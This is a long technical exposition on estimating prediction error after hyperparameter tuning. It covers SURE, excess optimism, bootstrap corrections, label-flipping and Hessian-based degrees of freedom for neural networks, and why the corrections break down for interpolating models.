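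A suitable ρ is harder to choose in advance with small refits than with full-size ones. For least squares on p inputs, a refit on m observations has an alignment of about ρσ²p/m, while the full fit has σ²p/n. With n = 8,000 and m = 219, ρ = 1 would overstate the alignment by a factor of 37, so ρ would have to be about 1/37. For a linear method, the estimate is also proportional to ρ. In the sine experiment, ρ ranged from 0.1 to 5, and comparison with the true error showed which value worked. Hu and Simchi-Levi describe a way to set ρ from the data by first bounding r, but the experiments keep ρ fixed within each run and compare a grid of values. The results show that a good ρ exists for these models, but not whether someone could find it without held-out data.

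## Choosing the lowest estimate and reporting its error

The usual rule is to pick the candidate with the lowest corrected error. People often then report that value as the candidate's error, but it is much less reliable for this than for choosing a candidate. As in the ridge example, most of the noise in the scores cancels when we compare candidates but remains in a reported error. The reported error is also too low on average, because we picked the candidate for its low score.

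### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose ten candidates all have a true error of 1, and each has an unbiased score with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the scores are independent, the lowest of the ten averages 0.85, because it is the score that chance pushed furthest below the true error. With 100 candidates, the lowest averages 0.75. For many independent scores with similar true errors, the bias of the lowest score grows roughly in proportion to √(2·ln B), where B is the number of candidates. *Reframing preprocessing selection as model-internal calibration in near-infrared spectroscopy* (2026) uses this formula to help explain why nine preprocessing options did about as well as a hundred. By this formula, going from 135 to 1,500 candidates raises the bias by only 22%.

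The bias is much smaller when all candidates share the same data. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, ran a language model on multiple-choice questions under eight settings and picked the setting with the highest accuracy. Over 20,000 random draws of 64 questions, the winning score averaged 3.09 percentage points above the true accuracy of the best setting. The winner's true accuracy averaged 0.44 points below the best setting's, so the winning score overstated it by 3.53 points. When each setting instead got its own eight questions, the winning score averaged 18.87 points above the best setting's true accuracy, and the winner's true accuracy averaged 2.54 points below it. With shared questions, a hard draw lowers all eight scores together, so it doesn't favour any setting. SURE likewise scores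 every candidate on the same responses.

### Excess optimism

Tibshirani and Rosset call the bias of the lowest SURE value the *excess optimism*:

excess optimism = error of the tuned method − expected lowest SURE

The tuned method is the whole procedure of computing SURE for every candidate and returning the fit with the lowest value. Its error is the in-sample error averaged over repeated draws of the noise. The optimism identity holds for this procedure as for any other, so the excess optimism equals 2σ²/n times the *excess degrees of freedom*. These are the degrees of freedom of the whole procedure minus the average number used in the selected candidate's SURE.

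Excess optimism also limits how much we lose by having to choose from the data. Let b be the candidate with the lowest true error. We don't know which one it is, but on every data set the lowest SURE is at most the SURE of b. The same holds on average, and SURE is unbiased for b because b doesn't depend on the data:

expected lowest SURE ≤ expected SURE of b = error of b

Adding the excess optimism to both ends gives

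error of the tuned method ≤ error of b + excess optimism

The proof uses only the unbiasedness of each score, so it also covers scores from held-out data and, approximately, cross-validation. In the language-model example, the excess optimism is 3.53 points and the loss from choosing is 0.44 points, well within the bound. The inequality is useful only when we can show that the excess optimism is small. Negative excess optimism would mean that tuning beats every fixed candidate. Tibshirani and Rosset found no reasonable case where this happens, but they could not prove that it never does.

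### The shrinkage example, completed

In the earlier shrinkage example, 100 responses with noise variance 1 have squares that add up to L = 300, and the method divides each response by 1 + s. SURE was lowest at s = 0.5, with a value of 1.667. The best s has a formula, so we can write the tuned fit directly in terms of the responses:

ŷᵢ = (1 − nσ²/L) · yᵢ

Changing yᵢ now affects the fitted value in two ways, because L also contains yᵢ². The derivative is (1 − nσ²/L) + 2nσ²yᵢ²/L², and adding it up over the observations gives

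n·(1 − nσ²/L) + 2nσ²/L

SURE already includes n·(1 − nσ²/L) = 66.7 degrees of freedom but omits another 2nσ²/L = 200/300 = 0.67. The corrected error estimate is 1.667 + 2 · 0.67/100 = 1.680.

If L is at most nσ², the tuned method sets every fitted value to zero and the excess term is zero. Otherwise the term is below 2. Tibshirani and Rosset conclude that tuning adds at most 2 excess degrees of freedom, although s can take infinitely many values. So the excess optimism is at most 4σ²/n, or 0.04 in this example. If the squares of the true means add up to 200, the fitted values from the best fixed s have an expected total squared distance of 66.7 from the true means, and tuning adds at most 4 to that.

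The tuned fit closely resembles the James-Stein estimator of 1961, which multiplies each response by 1 − (n − 2)σ²/L, or by zero if that factor is negative. In the example, the factor is 0.673, against 0.667 for SURE. James and Stein proved that their shrinkage beats the raw responses for any true means when n is at least 3. The SURE-tuned version does so when n is at least 5, and its corrected score shows why. For L above nσ², the score simplifies to

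2σ² − (n − 4)σ⁴/L

The raw responses have an in-sample error of 2σ², like any interpolator, and the score is always below that. (For smaller L the score is L/n, which is at most σ².)

The bound of 2 also applies to shrinking a least-squares fit by a single factor. Nobody had such a bound for ridge regression when Tibshirani and Rosset wrote their paper. The best ridge penalty has no formula and may jump as the responses change.

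### Choosing among regression models

Suppose the candidate regressions are nested, meaning that each adds inputs to the one before in an order fixed in advance. Tibshirani and Rosset prove that if no input has any effect, choosing by SURE has between 0 and 10 excess degrees of freedom, however many models there are. The excess is well below 10 when the models grow by one input at a time from an empty model. An exact calculation gives 0.42 with one input, 1.4 with ten, and about 1.6 with any large number.

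Searching all subsets adds far more optimism than searching nested models. In 1992 Breiman roughly calculated an excess optimism of 0.84pσ², summed over the observations, for p perpendicular inputs with no effect. This equals 0.42 extra degrees of freedom per input, the same as found earlier for selection by Cp. With 100 such inputs and 200 observations, the lowest score understates the error by 0.42σ² per observation, compared with about 0.016σ² for the nested models built from the same inputs.

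Tibshirani and Rosset also bounded the excess for any finite collection of regressions when some inputs do have effects. Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021), in *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"*, found an error in that argument. The winner's fitted values are a projection of the true means plus a projection of the noise, and the calculation left out the true means. The missing term, the noise multiplied by the projected means, averages zero for a model fixed in advance, but the winning model depends on the noise, so the average need not be zero. The term vanishes when all the true means are zero, so the results for inputs without effects still hold. The shrinkage bound has a separate proof.

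Their corrected bound depends on the number of candidates, N, and on r, the best candidate's expected total squared distance from the true means in units of σ². When r is larger than log N, the excess degrees of freedom are at most a constant times √(r·log N). If r grows faster than log N, this excess goes to zero as a share of r, and the tuned method does nearly as well as the best candidate, which was the original argument's main conclusion. Cauchois and colleagues also extend the result from regressions to other linear smoothers, such as kernel ridge regression on a finite grid of penalties, and nearest-neighbour averages when no training point is a neighbour of too many others. They don't specify the constant in the bound, so it can't be used to calculate a numerical correction.

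### Estimating the excess by simulation

Most tuned methods have no formula for the excess optimism. Tibshirani and Rosset estimate it with a bootstrap, which generates artificial data sets and repeats the tuning on each.

1. Tune the method on the real responses and keep the winner's fitted values.
2. Add independent normal noise with variance σ² to those fitted values to create artificial responses.
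3. Run the whole procedure on the artificial responses, computing SURE for every candidate and picking the lowest. Record the new winner's fitted values and the degrees of freedom that SURE counted for it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. For each observation, compute the covariance between its artificial response and its fitted value across the repetitions. Add up the covariances and divide by σ².
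6. Subtract the average number of degrees of freedom recorded in step 3. The result estimates the excess degrees of freedom.
7. Multiply the result by 2σ²/n and add it to the lowest SURE from the real data.

The covariances in step 5 remain valid when the choice of hyperparameter jumps from one value to another.

Tibshirani and Rosset tested the procedure on shrinkage and on soft-thresholding (the lasso with perpendicular inputs), with 10 to 5,000 observations. When the true means were not all zero, the bootstrap estimated far too few degrees of freedom for the tuned method. It also underestimated the number that SURE counts by a similar amount, so its estimate of the excess, which is the difference between the two, was still reasonably accurate, though often somewhat low with many observations. Centring the artificial data on the raw responses, as Breiman and Ye had suggested, gave erratic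 estimates of the excess. For soft-thresholding, the excess grew roughly like log n, so the excess optimism per observation still shrank quickly.

With ten candidates and 1,000 repetitions, the bootstrap requires 10,000 fits. Each fit is only a matrix multiplication for a linear smoother, but this many fits is impractical for models that are slow to train. The coupled bootstrap, which also accounts for the tuning step, would require 1,000 fits with 100 draws.

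### Large grids, flat minima and the noise in SURE

The number of hyperparameters is a better guide to excess optimism than the number of grid points. A finer grid adds little, because neighbouring values give almost the same fit, but extra hyperparameters can add much more. Suppose we split the 100 responses of the shrinkage example into ten groups of ten and give each group its own s. SURE is then a sum of ten terms that are minimized separately, and each group can add up to 2 excess degrees of freedom. The limit rises from 2 to 20, and the possible excess optimism from 0.04σ² to 0.4σ².

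The excess also depends on the shape of the SURE curve. For a curve with a single smooth minimum, Tibshirani and Rosset derive a formula in which the excess falls as the minimum becomes more sharply curved, because noise then moves the chosen hyperparameter less. If the curve has two minima of similar depth, the choice can jump between them. In one of their illustrations, changing a single observation from 0.3 to 0.4 moved the best hyperparameter value from about 0.75 to about 1.75. The formula leaves out the degrees of freedom that come from such jumps.

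To decide whether two candidates really differ, we need to know the sampling noise of SURE. *Second Order Stein* (Bellec and Zhang, 2018) gives an exact formula for the variance of the difference between SURE and the true squared distance. For a least-squares fit that includes every input that matters, the standard deviation of this difference is σ²·√(2/n) per observation, regardless of the number of inputs. With 50 observations and a noise variance of 2, as in the earlier ridge example, that standard deviation is 0.4.

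Comparisons between candidates are more precise. For two linear smoothers with matrices S and T, applying the formula to the difference between their scores, summed over the observations, gives a variance that we can estimate without bias by

4σ² · (sum of squared differences between the two fits) + 4σ⁴ · trace of (S − T)²

For λ = 1 and λ = 4 in the ridge example, the sum of squared differences is 1.95 and the trace is 0.19. The variance is 18.6, so the standard error is 4.3 in total and 0.086 per observation. That is about a fifth of 0.4, but the two corrected errors differ by only 0.021, so we can't tell from the data which penalty is better. The corrected error for λ = 25 is 0.77 higher than for λ = 1, with a standard error of 0.36, so λ = 25 is probably a worse choice.

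When two scores are this close, the true errors are usually close too, so one can prefer the candidate that is simpler to use or needs less computation. Plotting the whole curve is worthwhile because it also reveals any second minimum and shows whether the minimum lies at the edge of the grid, in which case the range should be extended.

### Cross-validation and untouched test data

Cross-validation scores have the same bias, because they are also noisy estimates from which we take the lowest. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates this with the choice of k in a nearest-neighbour method. The validation error is unbiased for each individual k but biased for the selected k. The book recommends keeping a third subset of the data unused until the final evaluation. Nested cross-validation does this in rotation, repeating the tuning inside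 each training part and scoring the selected model on data that the tuning never used. Varma and Simon showed in 2006 that it removes the bias in simulated data.

Selection can lead to a worse model as well as a misleading error estimate. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed published tuning runs that had used held-out data or cross-validation, excluding runs where tuning could barely improve the model. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final choice was at least as good on test data as every earlier choice. In about 10%, it was worse than the first configuration tried. Larger data sets and repeated cross-validation reduced the problem. Longer searches made it more likely, though the effect diminished as searches grew.

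Picking a hyperparameter value does not require a test set. Reporting the error may not require one either, if there is a single hyperparameter and the conditions for SURE hold. In the shrinkage example, the correction for tuning is 0.013, much smaller than SURE's standard error of about 0.1. A test set also has sampling noise. If prediction errors are normal, 50 test points estimate the error with a relative standard error of 20%, and measuring a difference of 0.013 would take more than 30,000 points.

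An untouched test set is necessary in several other situations:

- People made choices that a program can't repeat, such as dropping outliers or trying another type of model after seeing the results.
- The noise variance is only a rough guess, and its error would go directly into the quoted value.
- Someone will use the number to decide whether the model is accurate enough, and the bootstrap is too expensive to run.
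- The model will predict at new inputs, where the in-sample error may be the wrong quantity.

A reported SURE value should come with its estimated excess optimism and a standard error. Readers also need to know how many hyperparameters and candidates the search covered, where σ² came from, and that the value estimates in-sample error.

When data are too scarce for a test set, adding random noise to the selection step can replace one. *Prediction error after model search* (2016) adds normal noise to the responses before choosing a model and derives an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's error, assuming normal data. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) instead adds noise to the validation scores. It makes two noisy copies of the scores that are nearly independent in large samples, selects a model with one copy, and estimates that model's error from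 the other. This requires an estimate of how the scores vary together but no new fits. Both methods estimate the error of the model that the noisy selection picks, which may be slightly worse than the model with the lowest original score.

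## Degrees of freedom measured in trained neural networks

The perturbation methods described earlier also work for trained networks. Most published experiments use classifiers, for which log loss usually replaces squared error and the correction takes a slightly different form.

### From squared error to log loss

Suppose each label yᵢ is 0 or 1, with true probability μᵢ and fitted probability ŷᵢ of being 1. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the observed label. The deviance is twice the log loss, summed over the observations. A fitted probability of 0.9 adds 0.21 to the deviance if the label is 1 and 4.61 if it is 0.

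The deviance of one observation has a convenient form in terms of the log-odds, zᵢ = log(ŷᵢ/(1 − ŷᵢ)):

−2 · [yᵢ·zᵢ + log(1 − ŷᵢ)]

Only the first term involves the label. A fresh label at the same inputs has the same mean and is independent of the fit, so the steps that led to the optimism identity now give

expected deviance on fresh labels = expected training deviance + 2·Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, zᵢ)

This is Efron's covariance formula for log loss, with the log-odds in place of the fitted value and no σ². The variance of a 0/1 label is μᵢ(1 − μᵢ), so there is no separate noise level to estimate.

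Since yᵢ takes only two values, the covariance also has an exact expression that does not require Stein's lemma. Hold the other labels fixed and compare the fits with yᵢ = 1 and yᵢ = 0:

Cov(yᵢ, zᵢ) = μᵢ(1 − μᵢ) · (zᵢ when yᵢ is 1, minus zᵢ when yᵢ is 0)

averaged over the other labels. This still contains the unknown μᵢ, which the usual approximation removes. A small change in ŷᵢ changes the log-odds by that amount divided by ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ). If ŷᵢ is close to μᵢ, the two variance factors cancel, and what remains is the slope of ŷᵢ in yᵢ, with the label treated as a number that can move slightly. The sum of these slopes is the degrees of freedom, and the score for comparing models is

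training deviance + 2·df

Akaike's criterion (AIC) has the same form with the number of parameters in place of df. For average log loss, the correction is df/n.

The approximation is accurate when one label has little influence on the fit, and poor when the fit follows each label closely. For example, if the true probability is 0.3 and flipping the label from 0 to 1 moves the fitted probability from 0.28 to 0.32, the average slope and the exact covariance are both 0.04. If the flip instead moves the fitted probability from 0.01 to 0.99, the average slope is 0.98 but the exact covariance is 1.93.

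### Sigmoid networks on synthetic data and images

Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the score to several classes and ran an early systematic test on networks. With K classes, each label becomes K − 1 indicators, and df is the sum of the slopes of the matching fitted probabilities. They estimated this sum with the Monte Carlo method described earlier, using one normal probe, a step size of 0.00001 and the same random seed for both training runs.

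They justified the method by arguing that the fitted probabilities are smooth functions of the labels after any number of gradient steps. The starting weights don't depend on the labels, and because sigmoid units and the log loss are smooth, each step keeps the weights smooth functions of the labels. This argument does not cover networks of ReLU units, whose gradients jump when a unit switches on or off.

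Gao and Jojic checked their estimates on logistic regression with four classes and 100 observations, and they were very close to the number of parameters. They also trained a small network with nine parameters on the exclusive-or function, which has two binary inputs, and always found 4 degrees of freedom. They attribute this to symmetries that tie the weights together, but a simpler explanation is that the two inputs have only four possible combinations. A model that fits the average label for each combination has 4 degrees of freedom, however many parameters it has.

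Gao and Jojic's main experiments used fully connected networks with one to four hidden layers of equal width. The synthetic data had 5,000 observations with 30 inputs, and a random network generated labels in four classes. The other two data sets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with 50,000 training images in ten classes. Before training on the labels, Gao and Jojic pre-trained every layer to reconstruct partly erased inputs.

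On the synthetic data, the networks had roughly one degree of freedom for every hundred parameters. Wider networks had more degrees of freedom, and among networks with the same number of parameters, deeper ones had fewer. The same patterns held on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though extra layers added more degrees of freedom there than on the synthetic data. Weight decay, a ridge-type penalty on the weights, had a strong and very nonlinear effect on the degrees of freedom for all three data sets. Randomly dropping units during pre-training made little difference on the synthetic data, more on MNIST and the most on CIFAR-10.

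The largest synthetic-data network, with four layers of 100 units, has 33,804 parameters. AIC would add 33,804/5,000 = 6.8 to its average log loss, although guessing all four classes with equal probability gives a loss of only 1.39. With about 340 degrees of freedom, or one for every hundred parameters, the correction is 0.07.

Gao and Jojic compared both scores with the error from five-fold cross-validation, using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the networks in the same order.

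| Data | Training deviance + 2·df | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.987 | −0.671 |
| MNIST | 0.985 | −0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | −0.782 |

On every data set, the corrected score and cross-validation also picked the same network.

#### What limits the result

The correlations are less informative than they look. On MNIST, the AIC penalty per image ranges from 1.6 for the smallest network to about 40 for the largest, so AIC ranks the networks almost purely by size. A correlation of −0.947 therefore means that cross-validated error fell nearly steadily as the networks grew. Training deviance probably fell too, so the small correction may have contributed little to the ordering. Gao and Jojic do not report how well training deviance alone ranks the networks.

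The networks also differed widely, with widths from 100 to 700 on the images. Tuning often means choosing between closer options, such as two similar values of weight decay. Gao and Jojic measured degrees of freedom over a range of weight decay values but reported the correlations only for the comparison of architectures. Their networks were small, pre-trained and made of sigmoid units, so the experiments did not cover convolutional networks, for example.

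The theory does not fully explain the close match between the two rankings either, so the match is an empirical finding about these networks. The identity concerns fresh labels on the same images, whereas cross-validation measures error on new images. A second reading of an MNIST digit would almost always give the same label, so the optimism for fresh labels is close to zero. The penalty is still positive because the derivation treats each label as a random draw from the network's own predicted probabilities.

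Cross-validation is an imperfect reference too. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) reports a simulation based on 200 transplant patients, in which a logistic regression was refitted to 100 sets of artificial labels. The cross-validated deviance averaged 1.16 per patient, while the true deviance averaged 1.07. But across the 100 sets, the cross-validated deviance tended to fall as the true deviance rose. Cross-validation estimated the method's average error but did not track the error of each fit.

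### Small networks with yes-or-no outcomes

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, used much smaller networks and data sets. To perturb the labels, they flipped a random tenth of them, retrained, and repeated this with a different tenth until they had flipped each label once. After 100 of these passes, they computed Ye's generalized degrees of freedom from the labels and fitted probabilities. In a check with three inputs and five hidden units, flipping between 1 and 20 of the 200 labels at a time gave nearly the same answer.

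They compared this sum with two measures based on the likelihood:

- The cross-validation measure is the log-likelihood on the training data minus the cross-validated log-likelihood. By the logic of AIC, this difference is the effective number of parameters.
- The null degrees of freedom are the average improvement in deviance over a constant prediction when the inputs have no effect on the outcome. For an ordinary regression model, this average is approximately the number of parameters apart from the intercept.

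In the main simulation, each data set had 200 observations, and each label was 1 with probability 0.3 regardless of the inputs. The networks had one hidden layer of 2, 5 or 10 units, with weight decay λ of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. Zhou and Landsittel averaged over 100 data sets per setting. The table shows six of the settings.

| Inputs | Hidden units | λ | Parameters | Label flipping | Null df | Cross-validation |
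|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 2 | 0.01 | 9 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 4 binary | 10 | 0.01 | 61 | 15.1 | 16.1 | 18.8 |
| 2 continuous | 2 | 0.01 | 9 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| 8 continuous | 2 | 0.1 | 21 | 26.8 | 31.0 | 31.5 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 0.1 | 101 | 116.4 | 156.8 | 149.1 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 0.01 | 101 | 178.4 | 219.2 | 403.6 |

Two binary inputs allow only four distinct patterns, so a network should have at most about 4 degrees of freedom, as in the exclusive-or example. Four binary inputs allow 16 patterns, and the estimate is 15.1. With continuous inputs every observation is different, and the degrees of freedom can exceed the number of parameters. The largest network has 1.8 degrees of freedom per parameter, whereas Gao and Jojic found about 0.01. No fixed ratio therefore converts a parameter count into degrees of freedom. Here the network had few observations and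 labels that were pure noise, and it could adjust its fit to match them.

A constant prediction has a deviance of about 243 on these data, so null degrees of freedom of 219 mean that the network reduced the deviance on random labels by about 90%, to roughly 24.

The three measures disagree most for this network, where the correction also matters most. Adding twice 178.4 to the training deviance gives a score of about 381, while cross-validation implies a held-out deviance of about 831. Both are worse than the constant prediction's, so either is enough reason to reject the network, but the corrected score understates its error by more than half.

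Zhou and Landsittel attribute such gaps to the likelihood-based measures, which they consider unreliable when the fitted model describes the data poorly. They recommend label flipping because it requires no likelihood and varies less, with a standard error of 0.95 for the largest network, against 57 for cross-validation. But a low standard error does not make it the right correction for log loss, because the fitted probability cannot move by more than 1, while the log-odds have no limit. In the earlier example of a fit that moves from 0.01 to 0.99, the slope was 0.98 and the exact covariance was 1.93. Over 200 observations these would add up to 196 and 386, a gap similar in size to the one in the last row of the table. Log loss also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A label to which the model gave a probability of 0.001 adds 13.8 to the deviance. The simulations in *Resampling Plans and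 the Estimation of Prediction Error* kept fitted probabilities between 0.005 and 0.995, which limits the contribution of each label to 10.6.

The measures differed less when a network of the same form had generated the labels than when the labels were pure noise. With 200 observations, ten inputs, ten hidden units and λ = 0.01, the cross-validation measure was 224 lower for network-generated labels than for pure noise, while the label-flipping measure was 1.6 higher. With 1,000 observations, the label-flipping measure was 102 higher for network-generated labels. A network's degrees of freedom thus depend on the true function as well as on the architecture and the penalty.

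Zhou and Landsittel also analysed 189 births, predicting low birth weight from up to eight characteristics of the mother. For each network size and penalty, they chose the subset of inputs with the best cross-validated log-likelihood. With two hidden units and λ = 0.05, they chose the mother's weight, earlier premature labour and hypertension. That network had 6.1 degrees of freedom by label flipping and 5.6 by cross-validation. The two figures agree partly because of how the inputs were chosen. The best of more than 250 cross-validated scores tends to be too high by chance, which lowers the degrees of freedom calculated from it.

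Their results also show that label flipping and cross-validation can rank models differently. For two hidden units and λ = 0.01, the training log loss plus the label-flipping estimate is 107 for the chosen inputs, 114 for all eight and 118 for a constant prediction. The cross-validated log losses are 110, 144 and 117. Both methods rank the network with the chosen inputs first, but only cross-validation ranks the network with all eight inputs below the constant prediction.

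Label flipping saved no computation in these experiments. Flipping a tenth of the labels at a time for 100 passes takes 1,000 fits, the same as repeating ten-fold cross-validation 100 times.

### Counting parameters through curvature

An older approach avoids retraining by using the curvature of the training objective at the minimum where training ends. This curvature determines how far the minimum moves when the data change. Moody used it in *The Effective Number of Parameters* (1992) to extend Mallows's correction to nonlinear networks.

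Suppose the objective is the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on the weights. Write U for its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights, and gᵢ for the gradient of fitted value i with respect to the weights. If response i rises by a small amount δ, the minimum moves by 2·U⁻¹gᵢ·δ, and the fitted value rises by 2·gᵢᵀU⁻¹gᵢ·δ. Adding up the slopes gives the effective number of parameters:

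p_eff = 2·Σᵢ gᵢᵀU⁻¹gᵢ

This is the divergence, calculated at the minimum instead of by refitting. It equals p for least squares and gives the earlier formula for ridge regression. Moody showed that, for small noise, the expected error on fresh responses at the same inputs exceeds the expected training error by about 2σ²·p_eff/n. The noise does not have to be normal.

For a nonlinear model, U contains a term that multiplies the residuals by the second derivatives of the fitted values. Dropping this term treats the network as a linear model and gives a simpler formula, of the same form as for ridge. Moody tested both formulas on a sum of three sigmoids fitted to 50 noisy points, at a range of weight decay values. He calculated the true effective number of parameters from the training and test errors averaged over ten training sets. The full formula agreed with it to within experimental error,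 but the simpler one agreed only when weight decay was very large.

Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994), in *Network Information Criterion*, allowed other losses, including log loss, and models that cannot represent the true function. Their criterion is

average training loss + trace(Q⁻¹G)/n

where Q is the Hessian of the average loss and G is the covariance matrix of the gradients of the individual observations' losses. A finite sample pulls the minimum away from the best possible weights. On average this lowers the training loss by half the trace term, compared with the training loss at the best weights, and it raises the true loss by the same amount. The gap between the two is the whole term.

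When the model is correct and the loss is log loss, Q and G are equal, and the trace is the number of parameters, as in AIC. But suppose we estimate a mean with a normal model that assumes a variance of 1, while the true variance is 4. The loss is (y − w)²/2 plus a constant, so Q is 1 and G is 4. The correct penalty is 4/n, four times AIC's penalty for one parameter. Kei Takeuchi had published the same formula in 1976, and it is usually called Takeuchi's information criterion. Unlike Moody's formula, it accounts for new inputs as well as new responses, using a large-sample approximation.

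Murata and colleagues warn that the criterion is suitable only for comparing nested models, such as networks that differ by a few hidden units. In large samples, the random error in the training loss is larger than the penalty. This error cancels when the models are similar, but not when one is a multilayer network and the other is built from local bumps.

#### When the minimum is not well behaved

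Both formulas invert a Hessian, which requires a single minimum that curves upwards in every direction. Networks often have no such minimum. If a hidden unit has an outgoing weight of zero, changing its incoming weights has no effect on the loss, so the corresponding rows of Q and G are zero and Q has no inverse. Two hidden units with identical incoming weights cause a similar problem. Murata and colleagues acknowledged this objection and expected a limiting value of the trace to still work, but did not prove it.

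A penalty on the weights helps. In simulations with 100 to 5,000 observations, *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (2023) found that a small ridge penalty made the estimated covariance matrix of the weights, which also depends on inverting the curvature, much more stable. Two other fixes are to ignore directions with very little curvature and to add a small constant to the diagonal of Q. Both make the trace depend on the scale of the weights. Without them, rescaling a weight leaves the trace unchanged because Q and G change together, but a fixed cutoff or constant does not change with them. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) notes the same dependence on scale in the effective dimensionality of the Hessian, a related count of the directions that the data determine.

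The formulas also assume that training has reached a minimum, which early stopping prevents. They describe how one minimum moves as the data change, so they miss cases in which slightly different data lead training to a different minimum. Retraining on perturbed labels captures the effects of both early stopping and switches between minima.

### Curvature tests on deep networks

In *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019), Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues tested Takeuchi's criterion on logistic regression, fully connected networks and small convolutional networks. They shrank the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels so they could compute the full matrices, and inverted the Hessian only in directions of significant curvature. Across architectures, data sets, learning rates, batch sizes and sample sizes, the criterion closely tracked the gap between training and test loss. The trace of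 the Hessian alone, a common measure of how flat a minimum is, tracked the gap much less closely.

However, they computed both matrices on test data. The result supports the theory, but it does not remove the need for held-out data, and anyone with a test set can measure the gap directly. Training data would not be an adequate substitute if the network fits its labels almost exactly, because the gradients of the individual losses would then be close to zero, and so would the estimated penalty.

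In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) extended the test to more than 5,000 trained networks with 12 architectures, the largest with about 134 million parameters. An exact calculation would take about 200 terabytes of memory even for ResNet-8, a small image classifier, so for the larger networks they kept only the diagonals of the two matrices or used the ratio of their traces.

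They argue that the criterion is valid in the kernel regime, where the minimum is unique. It correlated well with the gap for networks with many more parameters than observations, which they treat as being near this regime. Outside the regime, the correlation did not hold, and for one three-layer network with far fewer parameters than observations it was negative even with exact matrices. They acknowledge that the number of parameters per observation is only a rough guide to the regime, and the criterion also worked for small linear networks where this number was low. They trained without batch normalization or data augmentation, both of which are common in practice.

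Naganuma and colleagues also used Takeuchi's criterion for tuning. They applied it in successive halving, which starts training with many hyperparameter settings and repeatedly drops those that look worst partway through. In a single comparison, with ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, dropping settings by Takeuchi's criterion kept the best one, while dropping them by validation loss kept the one that would have finished third. The method still used held-out observations, because they estimated the criterion's penalty on validation data.

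Okuno and Yano (2021), in *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, offer an alternative for networks outside the kernel regime that avoids the Hessian. They add noise to gradient descent so that the weights vary around the fit, and measure how much the loss of each training observation fluctuates. These fluctuations give an estimate of the generalisation gap that requires only first derivatives. They prove that the underlying quantity characterises the gap even in some models with more parameters than observations. They demonstrate the method on linear regression and on networks with somewhat more than a thousand parameters, far smaller than the image classifiers in the 2026 study.

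Information criteria did less well in a broader comparison, a 2026 benchmark by Nakai and others that Naganuma and colleagues describe. The benchmark evaluated more than 40 measures of generalization over 10,000 hyperparameter configurations. Information criteria often had negligible predictive power when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, but could become highly predictive when the distribution changed.

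## Why the correction fails for networks that fit their training data exactly

Many large networks fit their training responses exactly. The optimism identity still holds for them, but SURE becomes useless for tuning, and its other assumptions start to fail well before the fit is exact.

### Every interpolator gets the same score

As derived earlier, any interpolator has zero training error, n degrees of freedom and an in-sample error of 2σ². SURE also equals 2σ², because each derivative ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ is 1. For other methods SURE varies from one data set to the next, but for an interpolator it is 2σ² whatever the data are, so it is the same for any two networks that fit the training data exactly.

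The tie is correct for in-sample error but is little guide to the error on new inputs. Suppose there are 200 observations and the true mean is a linear function of ten inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1. The data also include 20,000 irrelevant inputs, each with a standard deviation of 0.01.

A nearest-neighbour rule predicts the response of the closest training point. Its expected squared error at a new input is the sum of the noise variance in the new response (σ²), the noise variance in the neighbour's response (another σ²) and the squared difference between the two true means, so it is at least 2σ².

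Minimum-norm least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the data exactly. The ten main inputs fit the trend, and the 20,000 small ones fit what remains at each training point. A new observation's small inputs are unrelated to those in the training data, so their contributions to the prediction nearly cancel out. They add about (200/20,000)σ² = 0.01σ² to the error. Estimating the ten main coefficients adds about 0.05σ², bringing the total to about 1.06σ². *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021), a survey, gives the general rule that for independent inputs, when the number of inputs p is well above n, the error from fitted noise is proportional to σ²n/p.

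Ordinary least squares on the ten main inputs alone has an error of about 1.05σ², both in-sample and on new inputs. SURE would estimate the error at 1.05σ² for this fit and 2σ² for the minimum-norm fit, although the two predict new observations almost equally well.

Patil and colleagues fitted minimum-norm least squares to 100 simulated observations with between 1 and 300 inputs. The degrees of freedom rose by one per input up to 100 and then stayed there, so SURE was the same for every model with at least 100 inputs. The model with the lowest error at new input values had more than 100 inputs. They also define degrees of freedom for new input values, which do differ between interpolators. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) analyses a case where each input is a noisy measurement of hidden variables, and the error at new input values falls steadily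 as the number of inputs grows beyond the number of observations.

Methods that avoid derivatives have the same limitation. The expected value of the coupled bootstrap, for example, is (2 + α)σ² for every interpolator.

The signs of this failure are a training error near zero, estimated degrees of freedom close to n and a nearly flat SURE curve. Candidates that stop just short of an exact fit can still differ slightly in score, but the one with the lowest score is usually the one that fits the training data least closely, regardless of how it behaves between the training points.

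### Estimating the noise variance without residuals

The usual variance estimate, RSS/(n − df), becomes 0/0 when a network fits its training data exactly, and it can be far too small even before that point. Suppose a network behaves like a linear smoother that has fitted 90% of the response in every direction, so df = 0.9n. If the responses are pure noise, the residuals are a tenth of the noise and the RSS averages 0.01nσ². Dividing by n − df = 0.1n gives 0.1σ², a tenth of the true variance.

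For a linear smoother, the correct divisor is

n − 2·df + (sum of the squared entries of S)

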